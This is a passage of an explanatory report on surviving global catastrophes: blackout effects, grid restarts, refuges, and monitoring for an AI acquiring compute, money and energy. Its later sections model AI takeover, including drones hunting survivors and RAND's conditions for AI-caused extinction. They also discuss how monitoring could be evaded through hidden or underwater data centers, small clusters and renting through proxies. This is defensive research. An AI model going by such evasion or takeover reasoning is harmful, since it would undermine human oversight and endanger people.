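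Water mostly kept flowing during the blackout, probably because many systems store it above the people who use it. In a longer blackout, the water towers would empty. Even in this one, Goiana-da-Silva and colleagues report, electric pumps failed in several Portuguese hospitals, especially older ones and those on high ground, and those hospitals couldn't provide dialysis. Some clinics without generators moved their vaccines to a supermarket's refrigerators.

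Batteries made a large difference to the phone networks. About 16% of customers on MEO, the Portuguese network with the most backup power, lost service at the worst point, compared with almost 70% on Vodafone. Norway and Finland require 4 to 24 hours of backup power at critical mobile sites, but Portugal had no such rule. Portugal's emergency text message reached only about 2.5 million people, less than half the number intended.

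Older equipment helped only people who knew how to use it. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of Spain's ambulance services had a plan for a power failure. Some had old radios that didn't depend on the phone networks, but staff seldom used them and often didn't know how.

### Deaths and costs

Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 Iberian blackout. Fires and fumes from substitute sources of light, heat and power caused four of them. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) looked for less obvious deaths by comparing the number of people who died with the number expected from earlier years, allowing for temperature and holidays. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days (95% interval 28 to 300), mostly among women aged 85 and over, and found no clear increase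 in Portugal.

The estimate for Spain is less certain than it looks. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated a similar increase of 147 deaths, but their uncertainty interval includes zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate falls to 72 over the whole week, and that interval also includes zero. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

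If a blackout of the same length hit the whole world and killed people at Spain's rate, it would cause about 28,000 deaths (range roughly 5,000 to 50,000). That is probably too low, because many countries have fewer generators and the weather in Spain was mild. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a study that linked the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States to a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths, about ten times the 2.4% rise in Spain. Multiplying the estimate by seven would not give the toll of a week-long blackout, because the first hours use up the batteries and tanks that keep the first day's toll down.

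Estimates of the economic cost to Spain differ by a factor of four:

- CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* puts it below €400 million. Card and cash data imply that household spending fell 34% on the day, but people made up more than half of this in the next two days. The estimate assumes that nothing except household spending changed.
- Spain's economy minister gave a preliminary upper limit of €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025).
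- The main business lobby estimated €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual GDP, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. It said that some industrial ovens were damaged and that oil refineries might need a week or more to resume full operation.

The refineries matter most for a longer shutdown. A country that turned its power back on after a week could still be short of diesel for some time, and people couldn't put off buying food and medicine until afterwards.

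### Losing only the internet

Cutting the internet disrupts more than websites, even when the power stays on. On September 29, 2025, the Taliban cut off the internet across Afghanistan for about two days. Mobile calls also failed because they depended on the same fiber-optic lines. Airlines cancelled flights, banks couldn't make transfers, and aid agencies still helping earthquake survivors lost touch with their staff.

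Afghanistan is one of the world's less connected countries, so it is a poor guide to what a rich country would lose. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2016 that a day without the internet costs a highly connected country at least 1.9% of that day's GDP. CaixaBank Research put the cost of the blackout at about 8% of one day's GDP. On these figures, cutting the internet does about a quarter as much economic damage as cutting the power, but Deloitte's estimate is ten years old, and far more now depends on a connection. During the blackout, online spending fell even in the parts of Spain that kept their electricity, probably because the servers were on the mainland.

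### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. Restarting a grid that has none is called a black start, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Operators open circuit breakers across the grid, so that they can reconnect it piece by piece.
2. They start a station that needs no outside supply. A hydroelectric plant is a good choice, since a battery or a small diesel generator can open its gates and the water does the rest.
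3. They send its power along a chosen line, the "cranking path", to a larger station, which uses it to start its own pumps and fans.
4. They reconnect customers in small blocks as generation grows. A block that is too large slows the generators and can shut everything down again. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) points out that returning customers draw more than usual, partly because so many machines start at once.
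5. They join the separate islands of live grid. The two sides must match in voltage and frequency, and their cycles must be in step. If one island runs at 50.0 cycles a second and the other at 49.9, they come into step once every ten seconds, and the operator has to close the breaker at that moment.

Portugal restarted its grid from a gas plant in the north and a hydroelectric plant further south. Spain had more help. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that France supplied up to 2,000 megawatts and Morocco 900. About half of Spain's demand was restored by 23:00. According to Digital Substation, restoration took a total of 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

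Those times are close to the best case, because neighbors still had power, most equipment was undamaged and nobody was interfering. Even so, some black-start units failed to start, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, and grid operators had trouble communicating with each other. The expert panel now wants mandatory black-start tests every three years or after major changes to the equipment.

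Nobody knows how long a national grid would take to restart without digital controls. A rough calculation suggests days. Spain has 680 transmission substations, and operators normally switch them remotely. Suppose 100 crews had to visit them all and each visit took three hours, including the drive:

680 / 100 × 3 ≈ 20 hours

This leaves out the thousands of smaller substations and assumes that no crew has to wait for another, although the order of switching matters. Crews would need radios that work without the phone network. They would also need to reach each substation before the batteries that power its breakers run down, often in less than a day.

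Real attacks and exercises provide a little evidence. In December 2015, hackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours, though the rest of the country's grid was still live. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to restore power within seven days of an attack on the US grid that overwhelmed the utilities' own ability to recover. In 2018 it had engineers practice restoring power on a small isolated grid on Plum Island, near New York, while another team attacked them.

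Manual control is sometimes worse than automatic control. Hand-switched equipment was one reason Spain's grid collapsed, and the expert panel wants to automate it. A grid can have automatic controls for problems that need a response within seconds and keep manual ones for a restart, but this means paying for both and training staff on equipment they almost never use.

### Making the worst outcome physically impossible

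Closing a breaker while a generator is out of step with the grid can wreck the generator. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, deliberately sent commands that repeatedly opened and closed the breakers of a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator at the wrong moments, until it shook apart. A hacker could send the same commands, and a country that lost its large generators this way could not restore power by restarting them.

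The laboratory later developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Engineers start by assuming that a skilled intruder will get into the network or is already there. They pick the few events that would be disastrous for the organization, such as the loss of its main generators. They map every system, supplier and person that each event involves, and then plan the attack as an intruder would. Finally, they look for a change that would stop the attack from causing the event, preferably one that software can't undo.

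The overspeed bolt on many older steam turbines is a good example of such a device. It is a weighted bolt in the turbine's shaft, held in by a spring. The outward force on the bolt grows with the square of the speed, so at 10% above normal speed it is

1.1² = 1.21

times its usual value. Engineers set the spring to give way at about that point. The bolt then flies outward and hits a lever that shuts off the steam. An intruder who controls every computer in the plant can't change the stiffness of the spring.

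Like other safeguards based on physical limits, the bolt works however the intruder got in, but it protects against only one disaster. A person or robot with a wrench could also remove it.

Ukraine's recovery by hand helped persuade Congress to pass the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in December 2019, as part of the annual defense bill. The act set up a two-year pilot program in which national laboratories and volunteer companies would look for weaknesses in energy equipment and test ways to isolate it, including analog and other nondigital devices. It authorized about $10 million for the program and required the Energy Department to form a working group and write a national strategy. The resulting *National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy* of 2022 recommends teaching engineers to design out the worst consequences and building this practice into standards. This advice is sensible,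 but the act didn't require any utility to install analog devices.

### Food without industry

A power failure lasting a year would prevent people from growing food, because modern farms depend on fertilizer, pesticides and diesel, and the factories that make these depend on electricity. David Denkenberger, an engineer who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), has studied this problem with colleagues for about a decade.

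Moersdorf, Denkenberger and colleagues estimated in 2024 how far yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall if industry stopped worldwide. Yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop, in the first year, when farmers would be rationing existing stocks, and by 35% to 48% once the stocks ran out. Some regions with highly industrial farming, including parts of Europe and the Americas, could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose much less.

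A 48% fall in crop yields would reduce people's food by much less than 48% if they ate the crops that now go to animals and industry. Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that of every 100 calories in the world's crops, 55 go directly to people, 36 to animals and 9 to biofuel and other industrial uses. The animals return about 4 as meat, milk and eggs, so people get 59. If yields fell by 48% and people ate everything that was left, they would get 52, which is 12% less than now. If yields fell by 35%, they would get 65, which is more than now.

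The total is therefore not hopeless, and earlier work by Denkenberger's group also concluded that everyone could be fed with the help of measures such as wasting less food and farming more land. Getting the food to people is harder. The calculation assumes that grain reaches cities without the usual trucks, ports and payment systems, that countries with a surplus share it, and that people have enough food stored to last until the next harvest. Preparation could improve all three, but according to Gruetzemacher, no government has acted on this research.

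The value of such preparation is even less certain. In 2021 Denkenberger and colleagues compared it with spending on AI safety. Using some inputs from a poll at an effective altruism conference, they estimated an 88% chance that the thirty-millionth dollar spent on preparation would do more good. The estimate was about 50% when one of them supplied the inputs.

### When people depend on the AI itself

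So far the harm has come from losing power and networks. Switching off only AI used to cause very little disruption, but it causes more as companies give AI agents work that people used to do. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies around the world that already use AI. Almost a quarter were using agents at least moderately, and only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Among all companies, including those that don't use AI, the share using agents that much is lower.

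Members of the US Congress proposed several laws in 2026 to make AI easier to switch off or control. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that might cause catastrophic damage. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that using such a switch could disrupt work around the world and that organizations need to plan for it. A contract with a second AI company would help if a shutdown order covered only one company's model, but not if it covered every company's models.

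Restarting the grid could also come to depend on AI. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* reviews methods that include reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error the best order for restarting a grid. The program might well do this better than people. But a utility that relied on it would need it most when the government had switched AI off, so the utility would also have to keep a paper plan and staff who had practiced with it.

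Gruetzemacher counts extreme dependence on AI as a form of loss of control. If people have forgotten how to run essential services, or can't agree to give up the AI that runs them, they can no longer switch it off, even if it never resists.

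## Refuges and isolated populations

Refuges can't protect most people, but they might save enough for humanity to recover. In the formula p = c × g × e, they lower only e, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everybody.

Isolation has sometimes worked well against disease. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, point out that American Samoa and New Caledonia had no deaths from the 1918 influenza because they enforced a quarantine. Western Samoa, a short voyage from American Samoa, let an infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its people. The Society for Risk Analysis's *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a more recent analysis that counts China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. Both kept trading with the outside world, whereas a refuge from a worldwide collapse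 would have to be self-sufficient.

### How few survivors would be enough

The mathematical case for refuges comes from the economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*. He starts from evidence that the severity of many kinds of disaster roughly follows a power law. The probability that a disaster's severity S exceeds some level s in a given period is

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

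where k and α are constants. The smaller α is, the larger the share of very severe disasters. For deaths in war Hanson uses an α of 0.41, which means that wars above any given size are only about a third more common than wars above twice that size.

No war has ever killed nearly everyone, so Hanson has to guess how the law continues. If people are all about equally vulnerable, a disaster strong enough to kill nearly everyone will almost always kill the rest too. His example then gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year. If people differ greatly in how well they can resist, he suggests that the number of deaths D follows

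1/D = 1/S + 1/T

where T is the total population. When S equals T, half the population survives, and when S is 99 times T, one person in a hundred does. The chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people alive is then only about 1 in 500,000 a year.

Both figures extrapolate from the record of past wars far beyond any war that has happened, so neither is a forecast. The 500-fold difference between them comes from the variation in people's ability to survive, and refuges are a way to increase that variation. Hanson accepts that preparing for near-extinction has little point if a disaster threatens everyone about equally.

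He uses 100 survivors as a reference point because genetic studies suggest that groups of about seventy people first settled Polynesia and the Americas. The 100 would have to live close together. If the survivors were scattered and couldn't reach each other, he thinks humanity might need many thousands of them.

An isolated population needs a minimum size partly to limit inbreeding. A population with N breeding adults loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variation each generation, which is 1% for 50 adults and 0.1% for 500. Conservation biologists have long used 50 and 500 as rough minimums for short-term and long-term survival, and some now recommend doubling both. Turchin and Green put the minimum for humans at 100 to 1,000 people.

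Hanson estimates that humanity could return to its present numbers and productivity within 20,000 years once the survivors' population was growing as fast as that of early farmers, which doubled about every thousand years. After 22 doublings, 100 people would become about 420 million, roughly the world's population in 1500. Humans can reproduce much faster than early farmers did. At 2% growth a year, 22 doublings would take less than 800 years, so the speed of recovery depends mainly on how productively the survivors can farm and how well they can treat disease.

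Hanson doubts that a well-stocked library would help much, because 100 people can't run an industrial society and most of the books would be useless to them. He suggests filling refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, and rotating them in and out so that they keep their skills.

### What a refuge needs

The philosopher Karim Jebari argues for refuges specifically as protection against events nobody has foreseen. In *Existential Risks* (2015), he points out that standard decision theory and risk analysis work from a fixed list of possible outcomes, so they can't deal properly with an outcome that isn't on it. Engineers take another approach and add barriers that limit the damage from many different failures. A ship's watertight compartments, for example, help wherever the hole is. Jebari proposes isolated, self-sufficient, permanently inhabited underground refuges as a similar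 barrier for humanity.

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists several requirements for a refuge. It must be isolated to keep the catastrophe out and secret to keep desperate outsiders away. It must be self-sufficient so that it can continue after its suppliers have gone, and permanently occupied because a catastrophe may come without warning. It also needs enough founders, some way to monitor the outside world, and conditions pleasant enough that people will agree to live there.

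Some of these requirements conflict. A refuge that people can reach easily in an emergency is harder to keep secret or free of infection. If it is permanently occupied, people have to live there even when there is no emergency, probably with regular deliveries that outsiders could notice.

Baum and colleagues' gold standard is "surface-independence", or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, which a refuge could achieve underground, underwater or in space. Food is one of the main difficulties. A hundred people eat about 220 tonnes of dry food in ten years, so a stockpile soon takes up a lot of room. Growing crops under lamps takes a great deal of power instead. Suppose the lamps turn half their electricity into light and the crops turn 2% of the light into food. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, so the lamps use

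100 / (0.5 × 0.02) = 10,000 watts per person

or a megawatt for a hundred people. Making food by chemical synthesis would take less energy, though Baum and colleagues warn that it may not taste as good.

Nearly all the electricity used in an underground refuge ends up as heat, which would make the refuge unbearable if it were not removed. One proposal is to run pipes through the surrounding rock, or to build near flowing groundwater or in ice. This would keep the refuge comfortable, but an attacker may be able to detect a steady source of heat in a remote place.

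### Refuges that already exist, and Beckstead's doubts

Many people already live in, or have access to, places that could serve as refuges. The table's information on Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, comes from Turchin and Green. The rest comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), whose figures are more than ten years old.

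| Place | People | How long they could last alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss public shelters | Places for the whole population, then 7.6 million | About 4.5 months on stored food |
| Shelters from one private American company | About 10,000 with access | 6 months to 5 years, according to the company |
| US nuclear submarines | Over 100 on each of 59 boats | More than 90 days underwater |
| Largely uncontacted peoples | Over 100 groups | Indefinitely |
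| Kerguelen | About 45, at a research station | Perhaps indefinitely, with 3,000 sheep on the main island |

Any new refuge has to improve on the refuges and isolated populations that already exist. According to Beckstead, building one helps only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they help civilization recover when those outside couldn't do so alone. He thinks most catastrophes fail at least one of these conditions.

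Some catastrophes are "overkill", meaning people in refuges would die too. He includes runaway AI here, because such a powerful hostile force "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". Others, such as earthquakes and hurricanes, are "underkill", since plenty of people would survive without a refuge. Refuges are also little help if the environment stays hostile for a very long time.

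Beckstead finds only two cases in which the people in a refuge might plausibly be the sole survivors of a period of intense destruction, and he doubts both. One is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, but it would take a special effort to infect more than a hundred isolated peoples. The other is the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon whose casing would turn into radioactive cobalt-60. Half the cobalt-60 decays every 5.26 years, so 88% would remain after a year, about as long as most shelters' food lasts. But there is no public record of anyone building such a bomb, and spreading the cobalt evenly enough to kill everybody would be very hard.

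After a famine or a social collapse, the food and skills in refuges would be a tiny fraction of what was left elsewhere. Beckstead thinks the best contribution of refuges might be coordination. Scattered survivors of a pandemic might struggle to organize, while a refuge could have farmers, tools and supplies in one place.

Turchin and Green reply that the gap between underkill and overkill matters more than Beckstead allows, because the most severe catastrophes are much rarer than slightly milder ones. How good this reply is depends on α in Hanson's formula. Suppose a refuge lets people survive disasters up to twice as severe as the mildest that would otherwise cause extinction. The fraction of those extinctions that it prevents is

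1 − 2^(−α)

This is 75% if α is 2, but only 25% if α is 0.41, the value Hanson uses for wars. The reply is therefore strongest for disasters whose frequency falls steeply with size. In a post announcing their paper, Turchin and Green guessed that islands would make survival possible in fewer than 1% of catastrophes, but argued that islands are still worth preparing because they are much cheaper than a base on the Moon or Mars.

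Beckstead also answers Jebari's argument from unforeseen threats. He says that if refuges do badly against nearly every known way of causing sudden extinction, they will probably do badly against the unknown ones. This induction is weak when the next threat is an invention unlike any known one. But there is no obvious reason to expect refuges to do better against such an invention than against known threats, especially if the inventor wants to kill everyone.

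### Three kinds of attacker

A refuge's value against an AI depends on what the AI does after the initial disaster.

An AI attacker might cause a collapse and then stop. Turchin and Green imagine a large army of drones that a computer virus or a wrong command has turned against people in general. Remote islands without robots could survive until the drones ran out of fuel, batteries or ammunition. A more capable AI might stop because it had killed the people who kept its power stations running. Against attackers like these, a refuge works much as it does in a war or a pandemic. Beckstead's doubts also apply, since many people outside the refuge would probably survive too.

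An AI might instead be indifferent to people but transform the planet for its own purposes, for example by building power stations and factories wherever they fit. Practically all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts. By a typical estimate of how the climate responds, warming the Earth by 10°C this way would take about 6,400 terawatts of nuclear or fossil power, which is about 320 times as much, or only a little over eight doublings. The heat would harm people in refuges even if the AI never looked for them. They would also have no safe time to come out while the AI kept its industry running, so five years of stored food would only delay their deaths.

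In the worst case, an AI hunts survivors, and a refuge's remoteness may not delay it for long. Suppose 10,000 drones each fly at 100 kilometres an hour and search a strip one kilometre wide. Together they would cover a million square kilometres an hour, so they could search all 150 million square kilometres of land in 150 hours, or about six days. This estimate ignores refueling, bad weather and people hiding indoors. Underground refuges and submarines would be much harder to find, but an AI that had won would have plenty of time to look for them.

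Having many refuges seems a natural answer. If there are twenty, and each has an independent 10% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

But now suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI finds all of them together, perhaps because they share a supplier or because one new sensor detects them all, and that otherwise each still has its independent 10% chance. The chance that at least one survives falls to

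0.1 × 0.88 ≈ 0.09

This is the common-cause failure that also defeats duplicate computers. Building a hundred refuges instead of twenty would raise the figure only to just under 10%. Reducing the chance of finding them all together from 90% to 50% would raise the figure to 44% with the original twenty. Making refuges different from each other would therefore be a better use of money than building more of them.

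The people hiding are also more likely to be found the longer they hide, even if their refuges share no weakness. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of finding each of the twenty refuges every year. After 50 years, a given refuge has about a 0.5% chance of still being hidden, and there is only about a 10% chance that any of them is.

Most advocates of refuges don't claim that refuges would work against such an attacker. Hanson writes about wars, plagues and earthquakes, and the hostile outsiders he worries about are looters. Turchin and Green recommend islands mainly for natural and low-tech catastrophes, and don't expect even a ship to another star to outrun a dangerous AI. They do suggest that a hostile AI might decide that hunting down small, remote groups that posed no immediate threat would take too many resources, but add that this calculation might change over time. The resources needed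 are more likely to deter an AI that has barely enough machines to keep itself running than one that can spare 10,000 drones.

### The Moon and Mars

A settlement in space would be as isolated as people could make it, but only if it didn't need supplies from Earth. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) gives a simple way to value one that already exists. If E is the loss of everyone on Earth, and q is the chance that the settlement would carry on after E, the settlement lowers the chance of losing all of humanity by

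Pr(E) × q

With a 1% chance of E and a q of 5%, the reduction is 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. A settlement that imports its medicines and control equipment could have a very low q. A planned settlement has a q of zero until people build it, and any new danger the project creates must be subtracted from the reduction.

Turchin and Green suggest trying the idea first on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, where a small seasonal station already simulates life on Mars. If people can't build a self-sustaining base there, they argue, they certainly can't build one on Mars. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) proposes storing data on the Moon to help survivors rebuild, but concedes that recovery would depend on how self-sufficient the first settlements were. A settlement might well outlast an AI that never left Earth, but it would be poor protection against one that could send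 a spacecraft after it, because the settlement would be very hard to hide.

### Whether an AI would leave any survivors

Refuges add little if some people would survive anyway. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate, but not whether an AI would try.

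Vermeer summarizes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone, even with fallout and nuclear winter, because people are too numerous and widely spread. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If the deaths were distributed evenly, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, the number in Hanson's reference group.

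The other two methods were more worrying. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, though the AI would still have to deal with communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Those gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, far longer than any shelter's supplies. The study concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

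- the objective of causing it
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report also says that a pathogen might not have to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centers. It adds that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

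Some forecasters also think that remote populations make extinction unlikely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median among experts on AI risk was 3%. One argument for low estimates was that an AI would have to kill even people in very remote places. But the median chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period also differed, at 2.13% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives a rough chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction, about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The groups seem to have disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would start than about whether anyone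 would survive it. The forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI.

One of the two main objections to the RAND study is that it tests three methods people already know about, while a superintelligence might use one they don't. This is a fair objection to treating the study as proof of safety, but it doesn't refute the narrower finding that killing everyone with the known methods would take a long, deliberate effort.

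The other reply is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The Netherlands, a country of about 9 million people whose army had already been losing for several days, surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could kill the rest later, by any method and at any pace. The number of people who survive the first attack would then be a poor guide to how many survive in the end.

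This reply seems the stronger one, because it implies that the number of survivors would depend on the AI's choice rather than on physical obstacles. Extinction would then depend more on the AI's objectives. An AI in complete control might have no reason to kill people who couldn't threaten it, but it might still destroy the conditions they needed to live.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but lose any meaningful influence over their future. They say an argument that humanity would go extinct has to include a mechanism that eliminates the survivors, because evidence of enormous destruction doesn't provide one. They apply the same standard to the other two outcomes, so a claim that civilization would never recover has to explain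 why the survivors couldn't rebuild.

### Surviving while the AI still rules

Refuges do much more to prevent extinction than to prevent disempowerment. Suppose an AI catastrophe leaves humanity with a 90% chance of avoiding extinction but only a 30% chance of keeping or regaining a real say in its future. People must survive to have a say, so the chance of avoiding both outcomes is also 30%. Refuges that raised the chance of survival to 100% would not change that 30% unless they also helped people regain control.

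After a war or a pandemic, survivors can come out and rebuild once the danger has passed, but if the AI is still in control, rebuilding may itself be dangerous. A hundred people in a mine might escape notice, but to recover they would have to grow into thousands of farmers, who need fields, fires and roads. On Hanson's timetable, they would be visible for many thousands of years as they grew. Turchin and Green suggest that an AI might ignore groups too small to threaten it, but this is least reassuring during recovery, because a group that succeeded would no longer be harmless.

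The people in a refuge therefore need something else to remove the AI. Its hardware might wear out. Suppose an AI had killed its human maintainers before it had enough robots and chip factories to replace them, and lost 10% of its servers every year. Half would be gone in about seven years and 99% in about 44. A failing power supply could shut it down much sooner. A submarine crew with 90 days of supplies or people in a shelter with five years of food might come out too early, but a self-sufficient island community could outlast the machines. If the AI can make its own chips and repair its own power stations, waiting doesn't help, and the survivors have to stay hidden or hope that it leaves them alone.

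## Detecting unusual acquisition of computing, money and energy

Monitoring is meant to help much earlier than refuges, which serve people who have already lost. It looks for an attacker who is still gathering computing, money, electricity, and people or robots to do the physical work. Bostrom and others have argued that such resources are useful for almost any large goal, so a defender can watch for their acquisition without knowing the attacker's plan.

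The drawback is that everybody else buys these things too.

### Existing records

Most of these purchases already leave a record somewhere. The table gives the usual arrangements in rich countries.

| Input | Existing records | Who sees them | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales by manufacturers and distributors | The sellers, and governments that license exports | At the sale, but resales may never appear |
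| Rented computing | Customer details, payments, hours of use | The cloud company | Almost at once, though outsiders usually have to ask |
| Electricity | Meter readings, requests for large new connections | The utility | Hours to a month for readings; large connections show up years ahead |
| Buildings and heat | Satellite images | Governments, and anyone who buys the images | Days to months, if somebody is looking |
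| Money | Transactions, and banks' reports of suspicious ones | Banks, then a government agency | In the US, up to 30 days after the bank notices, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect |
| Online accounts | Sign-up details and activity logs | The platform | At once, but it may not realize that many accounts have one owner |
| Hired people | Contracts, payroll and tax records | The employer or hiring website, then the tax authority | Weeks to more than a year |

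Whoever handles a transaction usually knows about it quickly but sees only a small part of what the customer is doing. A cloud company can tell that a customer has doubled its use of computing, and a bank can tell that the same customer's income has doubled, but neither knows about both increases.

Governments could also ask for better records. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training certain large AI models. Such checks would do little to detect an AI that rents computers through a real company or a willing person.

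### Tracking chips and finding data centers

Researchers have studied computing more than money or energy, mostly to find out whether countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips. Data centers are far more numerous, and more than 80% of their electricity went to work other than AI. Small sites are also easy to hide. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that many developers used at the time, draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes.

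To track chips, inspectors can count them and install cameras to check that none leave. A chip's location can also be checked by having it answer messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer in its place from somewhere else. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments or inspecting data centers, and they put location checks on chips in their lowest category, along with other controls built into hardware.

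According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but identified the buildings that house only 15%. Epoch was cataloguing large sites it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so a government with inspectors could do better. Still, the 4.5 million chips without a known owner would fill 450 clusters of 10,000. Nearly all of them are probably doing ordinary commercial work, which makes an exception hard to spot.

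The largest data centers are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and that satellites can detect its power lines and heat. Inspectors might still have to visit every aluminum smelter, since smelters need similar power lines and somebody could secretly convert one. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that sites equivalent to 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite. Below that size, the cooling equipment that distinguishes a data center from other buildings becomes harder to recognize.

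The chance of finding a hidden data center depends partly on when the search begins. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that someone could train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, though only under demanding conditions. Such a site would be easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Once finished, it would be much harder to find, although maintenance visits might reveal it. Underground sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but their builders could disguise the digging as mining.

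The sites that matter are also getting smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability about threefold each year, and that new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. If both rates continued, the power needed would fall by a factor of 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 H100s now draws about 120 megawatts. Two years later, the same result would take

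120 / 4.8² ≈ 5 megawatts

which is less than the 5,000-chip cluster that a government could probably hide today. Developers may also be able to split one training run among twenty such clusters in different places. And an AI that has finished training can run on a single server, which no satellite will find.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a government overcomes all this and monitors 10 million companies, accounts and sites, of which 10 really are part of an attack. Its system catches 99% of the real cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones. That gives

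10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alerts

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

so the chance that a given alert is real is

9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The system is very accurate, but innocent cases outnumber real ones by a million to one. Catching 100% of the real cases instead of 99% would hardly change the result, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would make about one alert in a hundred real.

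About 45 people could check 10,000 alerts in a year if each alert took one working day. Keeping those people attentive may be harder, because someone who has cleared 999 cases in a row will be inclined to clear the next one too.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this arithmetic to intrusion detection in 2000. He imagined a network that produces a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one innocent record in 1,000, only 2% of its alerts would be real. For two-thirds of its alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only one in 100,000. Axelsson compared this standard with published test results. Detectors that flagged anything unusual had false-positive rates several orders of magnitude too high. A detector that looked for known attacks met the standard in one study but not in another.

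These results are discouraging for a vector-agnostic defense, because a defender who can't foresee the attack has no list of known patterns to look for and has to use the method that did worse. The tests are old, and detectors have improved since, but the volume of innocent activity they must ignore has also grown.

Banks have the longest experience of looking for suspicious behavior in ordinary records. People in the industry often quote a "false-positive rate" of 90% or 95% for money-laundering checks. This is the share of alerts that are false, not the share of innocent customers who trigger one, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.1% above. The corresponding figure in the example above is 99.9%.

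The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, published a survey of 19 American banks in 2018. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts the year before and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or 4%. At banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to further inquiries from law enforcement. Multiplying these gives

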